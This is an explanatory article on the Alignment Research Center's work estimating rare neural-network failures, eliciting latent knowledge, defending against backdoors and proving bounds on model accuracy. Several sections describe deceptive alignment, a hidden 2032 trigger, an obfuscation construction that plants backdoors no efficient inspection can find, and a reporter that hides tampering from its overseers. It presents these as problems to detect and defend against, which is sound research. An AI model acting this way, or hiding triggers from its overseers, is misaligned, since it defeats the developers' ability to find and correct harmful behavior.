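# The Alignment Research Center's theory program and how it differs from agent foundations

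## The Alignment Research Center and the problem it set itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Its main program aims to predict a neural network's behavior by mathematically analyzing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With such a method, a developer could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and train it to do so less often, even if no one had ever seen the model do it. Agent foundations, an older line of theoretical research, starts with idealized agents rather than actual networks.

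Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. He had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and had contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. His *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) described a nonprofit for "intent alignment", meaning work on what AI systems are trying to do. When ARC advertised for staff in early 2022, it had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu (Alignment Research Center, *ARC is hiring!*). It wanted strategies that would keep working however far machine learning scaled and whatever went on inside the models. ARC also housed ARC Evals, a team that evaluated existing models and has since become the separate nonprofit METR. ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests for AI systems.

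Christiano had left ARC by April 2024 and then served as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute. Jacob Hilton ran ARC in his absence. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and previously worked at OpenAI, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Christiano returned as executive director in summer 2026, with Hilton in charge of research. ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers, including both men. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the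 output of a model.

### One input in a billion

Suppose an AI assistant would do something catastrophic on one prompt in a billion and behave well on all the others. If its developer tests it on a million prompts drawn at random from the kind that users send, the chance of finding nothing wrong is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of a million, or about 99.9%. Even a billion runs would come out clean 37% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion runs without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when users send billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviors will occur.

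A large company could pay for three billion runs, but more testing would not solve the problem, because the rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a network that works out the current year from the dates and news in its input, and behaves normally unless the answer is 2032. Before 2032, perhaps one prompt in a billion would set off the bad behavior, but in 2032 nearly every prompt would, even though the weights had not changed. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs a distribution shift.

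Hilton used the example to illustrate deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal, and may behave badly later. Both a model like this and a harmless one would be expected to produce clean test results, so such results do little to tell them apart.

In adversarial training, a "red team" deliberately searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer then trains the model until those inputs no longer cause failures. Against the 2032 model, the red team could forge newspaper articles with later dates. But it would have to guess who will be president then, along with many other details, and a capable model may detect the errors and keep behaving well. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises a more mundane worry, that some users will search for harmful inputs with more resources than the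 red team had.

Search can also fail for a mathematical reason, as an example from cryptography shows. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of bits. It is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its prompt begins with a long run of zeros, no red team could find a triggering prompt in practice. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, but the example shows that search has no general guarantee of success, and under its worst-case standard ARC rejects a method if there is a plausible story of how it could fail.

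In both cases, though, the condition that triggers the bad behavior is in the weights. Hilton hopes that a method with access to the network's internals would find the branch that depends on the year, without needing a convincing forgery, so that a developer could remove it. Suppose the network treats the year as 2032 only when three internal signals fire together, one for the president's name and two for other details, and each fires on one prompt in a thousand. Some tens of thousands of runs are enough to measure each rate fairly well. If the signals are independent, the chance that all three fire is the product of their rates, one in a billion, so the developer can estimate the failure rate without seeing a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* works through a more extreme version, with three independent events of probability one in a million. Direct testing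 would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to detect all three occurring together, which has probability 10⁻¹⁸, while estimating each event's probability separately and multiplying would need about three million.

The estimate assumes that the three signals are independent. If all three respond to the same date at the top of the page, they fire together, the true rate is near one in a thousand, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a million. So the method has to find the relevant parts of the network and also detect how they depend on one another, in a system that nobody designed by hand. But it may not have to be very accurate. ARC argues in the tail-risk post that catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model will almost never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model sometimes takes one deliberately. Their failure rates should then differ widely, and a rough estimate could show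 which kind of model one has.

### Networks, averages and sampling

A neural network is a function of an input *x* and a list of weights *θ*. During training, the developer adjusts the weights to find values that give good outputs. Afterwards the weights are fixed, and the network turns each input into an output by a known sequence of arithmetic steps, but there is no explanation of why these steps produce the behavior they do.

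The simplest network in wide use is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and ARC has done much of its recent work on it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define one that alternates two operations. It multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function *φ* to every entry. With two such rounds and a last matrix at the end, the formula is

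*M*(*x*) = *W*₃ *φ*(*W*₂ *φ*(*W*₁ *x*)).

A common choice for *φ* is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without *φ*, the three matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the network could compute only linear functions. The number *n* is the width, and each application of *φ* produces one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues report their main experiment on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. Each such network has five matrices and about 328,000 weights. Language models use the transformer, a more elaborate design that contains MLPs, and the largest language models have trillions of weights.

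Describing how a network behaves in general requires a probability distribution over inputs, which specifies how likely each input is. The network's expected output is its average output under that distribution. The assistant's failure rate can also be written as an expected output by attaching a "catastrophe detector" to the model, a program that reads each output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so the expected output of the combined system is the probability of catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that catches every catastrophe a clever model might produce, and ARC treats that as a separate problem. Given the detector, the remaining task is purely mathematical. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call this task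 low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's output has some property when the property is too rare to show up in random samples.

The standard way to estimate a network's expected output is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on *N* random inputs and averaging the results. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. For Monte Carlo it equals *σ*²/*N*, where *σ*² is the variance of the output across inputs, so the typical error is *σ*/√*N*. Making the estimate ten times as accurate therefore takes a hundred times as many runs. Sampling is still hard to beat, because the formula holds for any network, however large, and using it requires no knowledge of how the network works.

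Sampling works poorly for rare events. For an event with small probability *p*, *σ* is about √*p*, and the typical error as a fraction of *p* is about 1/√(*pN*). If *p* is one in a billion, as for the assistant, an estimate good to within 10% takes about 100 billion runs. With far fewer than a billion runs, the estimate is nearly always exactly zero. Its squared error is tiny because zero is very close to one in a billion, but it doesn't give the developer the one thing they wanted to know. As a rule of thumb, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes sampling as essentially useless for probabilities well below 1/*N*.

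### Where the program came from

Two existing fields study a network's weights instead of sampling its outputs. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, and a proof that the assistant never triggers the detector would settle the matter, including for 2032. Mechanistic interpretability aims to find out what each part of a neural network does, usually in terms a person can follow. Proofs about large networks are very hard to produce, and a description in words does not yield a failure rate. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) presents ARC's work as an attempt to combine the two fields, using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. Such an explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because only an algorithm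 would have to use it.

ARC came to this from a different question, which was how to train a model to report what it knows. Its first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), imagines a "SmartVault", an AI system that guards a diamond. Its owners watch through a camera and train the system so that the diamond appears to stay in the room. A thief who tampers with the camera can then take the diamond while the picture stays the same. The AI may well have computed that the diamond is gone, and the owners would like to ask it. They can train it to answer questions correctly in cases where they know the answer themselves. But in all those cases, a model that reports what it knows gives the same answers as a model that reports what a human would believe after looking at the screen. The two differ only when the camera is wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting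 the first kind of model. As with the 2032 assistant, good behavior on every available example doesn't settle how the model will behave elsewhere. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC no longer pursues most of the report's approaches, but its website still gives the report as the account of its broader agenda, with mathematical explanations of network behavior as the most promising way to carry it out.

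The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit, took a theoretical approach to alignment before ARC did. It is the main center for agent foundations, research that seeks mathematical theories of how idealized agents form beliefs, make decisions, pursue goals and modify themselves. Typical questions are how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it could trust a successor more capable than it is. The rationale is that nobody can safely build a powerful agent without first understanding what an agent is. ARC instead studies whatever network training has produced, whether or not it is an agent, and tries to estimate a number that in principle has a definite value.

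The questions in ARC's publications have become narrower over the years. After the ELK report, ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), on how to estimate a quantity by reasoning that falls short of proof. In 2024 ARC and its collaborators published work on how to score explanations, on hidden backdoors in models and on rare outputs. In 2025 ARC put forward the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns whether surprising behavior in a computation always has an explanation that one can check. It also took up the concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. The MLP paper of 2026 is the first large result toward that goal, and ARC has since opened a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition host, to improve on the paper's algorithms.

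| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Eliciting latent knowledge* | How to get a model to report what it knows |
| 2022 | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | Estimation by unproved but revisable arguments |
| June 2024 | Alignment Research Center, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* | A way to score explanations of a network |
| September 2024 | *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* | When a defender can detect a hidden trigger |
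| September 2024 | Alignment Research Center, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* | The case for estimating failures without finding one |
| October 2024 | Wu and Hilton | Experiments on rare outputs of small language models |
| 2025 | The computational no-coincidence conjecture | Whether surprising behavior always has a checkable explanation |
| 2025 | Alignment Research Center, *Competing with sampling* | The matching sampling principle, a conjecture that analysis can always do as well as sampling |
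| May 2026 | Wu and colleagues | An algorithm that beats sampling on wide MLPs with random weights |
| 2026 | White-Box Estimation Challenge | A contest to improve that algorithm |

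## Testing ideas against the worst case

ARC tries to judge ideas on paper before anyone implements them. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI and looking for a plausible story in which that method produces an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule out the method, even if he considers the story unlikely. He also rules out a method if the resulting AI can't compete with one trained without it, since developers would then be tempted to use the unsafe version.

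A story counts as plausible until it contradicts itself or something known about the world, and much of the work is adding detail to see whether it does. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts what a camera will show by simulating atoms, and has no concepts a person would recognize. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are merely unfamiliar, was still plausible, so he went back to looking for a better method.

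The search can succeed in two ways. It may produce a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and researchers should then build and test it. Or it may produce a general account of why every algorithm fails, which would at least show what assumption about the world is needed for alignment. In 2021 Christiano gave the first outcome a 25–50% chance. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter.

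### One round with the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn the method into a two-player game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the model, and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would fail. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later commentary, describes this as close to ordinary philosophical method and favors treating the two players as cooperating.

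The ELK report uses the example of the SmartVault, whose AI contains a predictor that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The builder proposes to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they could be sure of the answers, and hope that it still answers truthfully on harder ones.

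The breaker then supplies a test case in which the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is. The builder wants a reporter that converts the first kind of variable into the second, called the direct translator. But training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe. Both give the same answers on every training scene, so the data provides no basis for selecting the honest one. The human simulator would miss any tampering that a person would miss.

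At this point the builder may argue that the breaker's case could not happen. Nobody had a convincing argument that training would avoid the human simulator, so the proposal failed. The breaker also has to show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The vault case meets this standard because the predictor could foresee the false picture only by representing the tampering somehow.

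Repairs prompt new counterexamples. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label the scenes using what only the operator knows. That would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone can with human concepts. The second kind of reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but that could take far more computation than training the predictor did. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator answers "yes" whether or not the diamond is there. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

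The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says working this way is fast, because it can consider many ideas and reject most of them without implementing anything. It also admits that it may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. For example, if ordinary training reliably produced direct translators, the builder's first proposal would work in practice, but ARC would have rejected it. Christiano answers the complaint that his stories involve unrealistically simple models by saying that he has seen no alignment method that needs complexity to work, so one that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too. That is a fair reply about complexity, but it doesn't cover the possibility that training has a helpful bias.

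### What a method may cost

Christiano and colleagues rejected the AI assistants because they would use too much computation. They want a solution to ELK that uses only a little more computation than training the AI without the solution. Christiano writes in his methodology post that it really matters whether the aligned version takes 1.01 or 101 times as many resources.

In theoretical computer science, an "efficient" algorithm is normally one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is impractical for inputs of even a few hundred bits. The polynomial-time standard is much looser than ARC's practical requirement. An algorithm that took *n*³ steps on a network with a trillion weights would need 10³⁶ steps. A polynomial-time method may therefore still be far too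 slow for ARC, and a proof that no such method exists would be very bad news.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly hopes to limit the computation needed for explanations by learning an explanation of a network's behavior while training the network. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* conjectures that finding the explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The simplest argument for this would be that explanations are no larger than models, so a search for 175 billion numbers could explain GPT-3, which has that many parameters. The post gives a counterexample to the claim about size, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but explaining a regularity on the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

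The post then repairs the argument. A small moving pattern called a glider can produce a regularity only if gliders often arise by chance as the game runs. A search that uses as much computation as running the game should therefore also find gliders. ARC had neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

### The backdoor game

Christiano compares these informal stories to those of early cryptography, when researchers described how someone might learn a secret but did not yet have exact definitions of security. ARC has reached exact definitions for one part of its problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors, which are modifications that make a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. The paper treats a backdoor as an analogy for deceptive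 alignment, where the trigger is a cue that training is over.

Let *F* be a class of functions that map a string of *n* bits to 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* fixes the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* from *F*. It must differ from *f* at *t*, but on a random input from *D* it may differ with probability at most *ε*.
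4. On a coin flip, the defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *g* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can run it on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. A defender who guesses wins half the time, and the class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker.

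The defender judges one input at a time, as a monitor on a deployed model would. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal. The trigger also has to be random, because an attacker free to choose it could take two functions that differ at a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was.

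With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size *d* of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, according to Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

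max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if *ε* is far smaller than 1/*d*, and has no such guarantee otherwise.

The attacker wins when *ε* reaches 1/*d* because the class can label some set of *d* inputs in every possible way. If these inputs are equally likely and labeled at random, flipping the label at a randomly chosen trigger changes only a fraction 1/*d* of the distribution. The result is still a random labeling, so the defender can't tell that a label was flipped.

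When *ε* is smaller, the defender can train a new function on examples labeled by the function it received, then apply the new function to the suspicious input. A small sample will probably contain none of the inputs on which *g* differs from *f*, so the new function approximates *f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and calls the input a trigger if the vote disagrees with the function it received. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an *ε* of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 examples, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

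ARC thinks the condition on *ε* is reasonable for deceptive alignment, because training would expose and correct a deceptive model that differed from an honest one more often than the condition allows. But the defense probably wouldn't work against deceptive alignment. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training, and a new model trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one.

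### What an efficient defender can do

The learning procedure in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some defense runs in time polynomial in *n* and 1/*δ*, provided that *ε* is below some inverse polynomial in the same quantities. They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a polynomial-time algorithm takes random labeled examples and, with high probability, produces a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Any class with such a learner is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner in the voting scheme.

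The converse fails for a class of 2ⁿ functions with completely random outputs. Any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose, yet no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. The proof assumes that every program has access to a shared source of random answers, and the paper conjectures that ordinary pseudorandom functions would also work.

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates and are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Efficient defense is impossible for the class of all such circuits under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. An indistinguishability obfuscator efficiently rewrites a circuit without changing its behavior, and if two circuits of equal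 size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key *K* to produce output bits that look random to anyone without the key. The original function *f* is an obfuscated version of this function. Once the attacker knows the trigger *t*, they "puncture" the key so that it works on every input except *t* and reveals nothing useful about the output there. To build the backdoored function *g*, the attacker writes the wrong bit for *t* into a circuit that uses the punctured key, then obfuscates the whole circuit. The functions *f* and *g* differ only at *t*, one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

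An intermediate circuit *h* shows why the defender cannot notice. It uses the punctured key but has the correct bit for *t* written in, so it behaves exactly like *f*, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from *g* only in the bit for *t*. To someone who holds only the punctured key, the correct bit looks random, so no efficient test can detect that it has been flipped. An efficient defender therefore cannot tell *f* from *g* and does only negligibly better than guessing. With unlimited time the defender would nearly always win, because polynomial-size circuits have a polynomial VC dimension and *ε* here is only 2⁻ⁿ.

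If these assumptions hold, no efficient method can work out from the weights alone how every finished network arrives at its output on a given input. Given *g* and *t*, such a method would find the written-in exception and win a game that no efficient defender can win. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, accepts this conclusion and notes that most cryptographers believe iO exists.

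The theorem does not rule out methods that work on narrower classes, and the paper gives one for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching left or right, until it reaches a leaf labeled 0 or 1. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf *k* steps down receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender follows the given input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

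Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and *ε* is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger's leaves in *f* and *g* are *a* and *b* steps down, at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of inputs reach both leaves, and *f* and *g* disagree on all of these. So *a* + *b* must be at least 60, which means at least one of the leaves is 30 or more steps down. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in *f* with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in *g*, where the defender will see it.

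This test takes no longer than running the tree once, and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a defense "mechanistic" if it relies in this way on how the function computes its answer. They hope such a defense could spot the part of a deceptive model that infers it is no longer in training. But decision trees are unusually easy to read. For formulas built from logic gates, a defender might look for gates that receive an unlikely combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, although every gate in it receives each possible combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula exposes the rare condition, so the defender has to consider how the gates work together. The paper leaves open whether an efficient defense exists for all shallow circuits, those whose depth grows only logarithmically with *n*.

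### Whether the standard is too strict

The paper concedes that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. ARC still defends its strict standard and the impossibility result's relevance to real models, arguing that trained networks are already obfuscated in a looser sense, since people have such trouble understanding them. That is weaker evidence than a theorem, because it shows only that current methods fall short. A better reason for strictness, given in the ELK report, is that a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. This is a good reason to want a worst-case method, but it doesn't show that one exists.

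ARC proposes keeping the standard and studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation. The defender in the original game sees only the finished function, whereas a developer has the training data and can record how the weights changed at every step. In the cryptographic construction, such information would be decisive, because anyone with the original key *K* could compute the correct output at the trigger and see that *g* gives the opposite one. ARC has since made monitoring training part of its plan.

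This answers the claim that iO makes the whole program impossible, but the paper does not prove that a training history is enough. The key is a short string that settles the question in one evaluation, whereas a training history records an enormous number of small changes to the weights. Nobody has shown which of those changes would serve the same purpose as the key, or that finding them would take little compute. A worst-case method also needs every possible behavior of a network to have an explanation. ARC calls this requirement the no-coincidence principle, and a counterexample to it could be an obstacle even for a developer who had watched every step of training.

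## Compact proofs of model performance and where proof becomes too expensive

One way to check whether someone understands a network is to ask them to prove something about it. ARC funded a project to find out how much computation such proofs take. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". Accuracy, like the failure rate of an AI assistant, is an expected output of the kind ARC wants to estimate.

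Each proof has two parts. The first is a short theorem showing that a certain calculation, applied to any weights of the right shape, never gives a number above the true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. They measured its tightness by dividing the calculated lower bound by the true accuracy.

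Proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy requires no understanding of the network if the proof can be very long or the bound can be trivial. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that. Every network has an accuracy of at least 0%, and applying generic inequalities to the weights often gives a bound that is little better. Gross and colleagues studied proofs between these two extremes.

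### The largest of four numbers

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained on Max-of-K, a task in which a network reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. Most of the experiments use four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Each transformer was trained from a different random seed and has no MLP and only one attention head, which controls how much the network draws on each number it has read. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

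The output is a set of votes for the 64 possible answers, and three parts of the network determine it:

- The QK circuit gives every number in the input a score, and the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
- The OV circuit turns each number into votes, which the network averages using those weights.
- The direct path adds some votes that depend only on the last number.

In the trained networks, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number, so 60 gets about e¹·²⁴ ≈ 3.4 times the weight of 59. The OV circuit mostly raises the logit of the number it reads. The network therefore finds the largest number by attending most to it, and copies it to the output. Inputs are hard when the numbers are close together. With one 60 and three 59s, the 60 gets only about 53% of the weight.

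Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for these networks. One of them, the "cubic" proof, relies on the split into three parts. To prove that the network is right on some input, it has to show that every wrong answer gets fewer votes than the right one. For a given wrong answer, let *d* be its lead over the right answer in the direct path, *vᵢ* its lead in the votes from position *i*, and *sᵢ* the score at that position. Its total lead is

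*d* + (Σ e^*sᵢ* · *vᵢ*) / (Σ e^*sᵢ*),

which has the same sign as Σ e^*sᵢ* · (*vᵢ* + *d*). That sum has a separate term for each position. Now keep the largest number and the last number, and replace all the others with copies of whichever one has the biggest term. The sum can only go up, so if the network is right on the new input, it is also right on the old one.

The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers, and each requires only a few cases. The proof computes the tables for the three circuits once, then looks up entries as needed. The order of the numbers slightly affects the votes, and the proof always assumes the least favorable order. This assumption lowers the bound to 95.3%, but the proof is about four million times shorter than checking every input.

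The saving grows with the length of the input. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

### What understanding buys

The other 100 strategies find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers. This is quick, but it can combine cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes +10 when the last number is even and −10 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −20. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case, which doubled the bound.

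| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, QK matrices never multiplied together | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column measures what we don't understand about the model by counting the values that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer such values, and Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. Part of this correlation is automatic, though, because looking up fewer values makes a proof shorter.

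Comparing networks under the same proof strategy gives better evidence. Some strategies assume that the score depends only on the number the network is reading, not on the last number in the input. Networks that fit this assumption more closely had tighter bounds, but even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness.

A proof can also show that an explanation is incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, but neither explanation was enough to prove a useful bound on accuracy. A fuller explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the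 other 55%, a weak bound may mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is wasteful, and it is impossible to tell which from the bound alone.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are unrelated, most of them cancel, and their total is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof fails.

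Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in the QK circuit, whose table of scores is a product of four matrices. They removed the main patterns from each matrix, and the remainder looked like noise. In one typical network, the product of the four remainders changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighboring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise has little effect.

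The shortest proofs have to skip that multiplication, because it takes too much computation, and bound the product from the separate matrices. Using the most that each matrix can stretch any vector gives a bound of 43 instead of 1.85. A faster method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gives 97. The cruder Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, gives 2,732, which would be enough to reverse the order of any two numbers from 0 to 63. The bounds are so high because these methods treat every matrix as if it amplified exactly the errors passed on by the one before. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why this doesn't happen.

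The same difficulty appears in MLPs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier work had described what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate integrals of the form

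∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] · cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

taken over a full circle, where *k* is one of a few frequencies and *c* is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation to the area under the curve.

Yip and colleagues checked every pair of inputs and found that the rectangles in their main network miss the true area by only 3% to 5%. Their proof, which uses the rectangles' positions and widths without running the inputs, could only guarantee an error below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A bound under 100% still carries some information, but this one is loose because the rectangles overcount the area where they crowd together and undercount it in the sparse regions alongside. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate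 the cancellation efficiently. The explanation held up fairly well across 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies those 100 networks used.

### Larger models and automated proofs

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for networks that do one small task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features" from one shared list. A general procedure then turns the crosscoder into a proof. It compares the description with the real network layer by layer, using the rule

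new error ≤ *K* × old error + error added at this layer,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* were 2 at each of 30 layers, an error in the first would grow about a billionfold.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The procedure gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, and adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap. The largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder described the model almost as well as before. It is therefore possible to search for explanations that make proofs easier, but the improvement so far is far from enough.

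*BlockCert* (2025) also combines errors across a transformer's blocks, using a theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean. But it measures each block's error on recorded inputs and has to assume limits on how much the later blocks magnify that error. Its guarantee for the whole model therefore depends on those assumptions and partly on the kind of sampling that a proof was supposed to replace.

Other recent work proves less about each network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automatically finds parts of vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies to pretrained transformers, and certifies that an attention mechanism seen on one input persists for all inputs within a bounded distance of that input. This is progress in scale, but it wouldn't help much with an assistant that misbehaves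 in 2032, because a prompt full of news from that year differs from today's prompts by more than a small change.

### Whether proof itself is the obstacle

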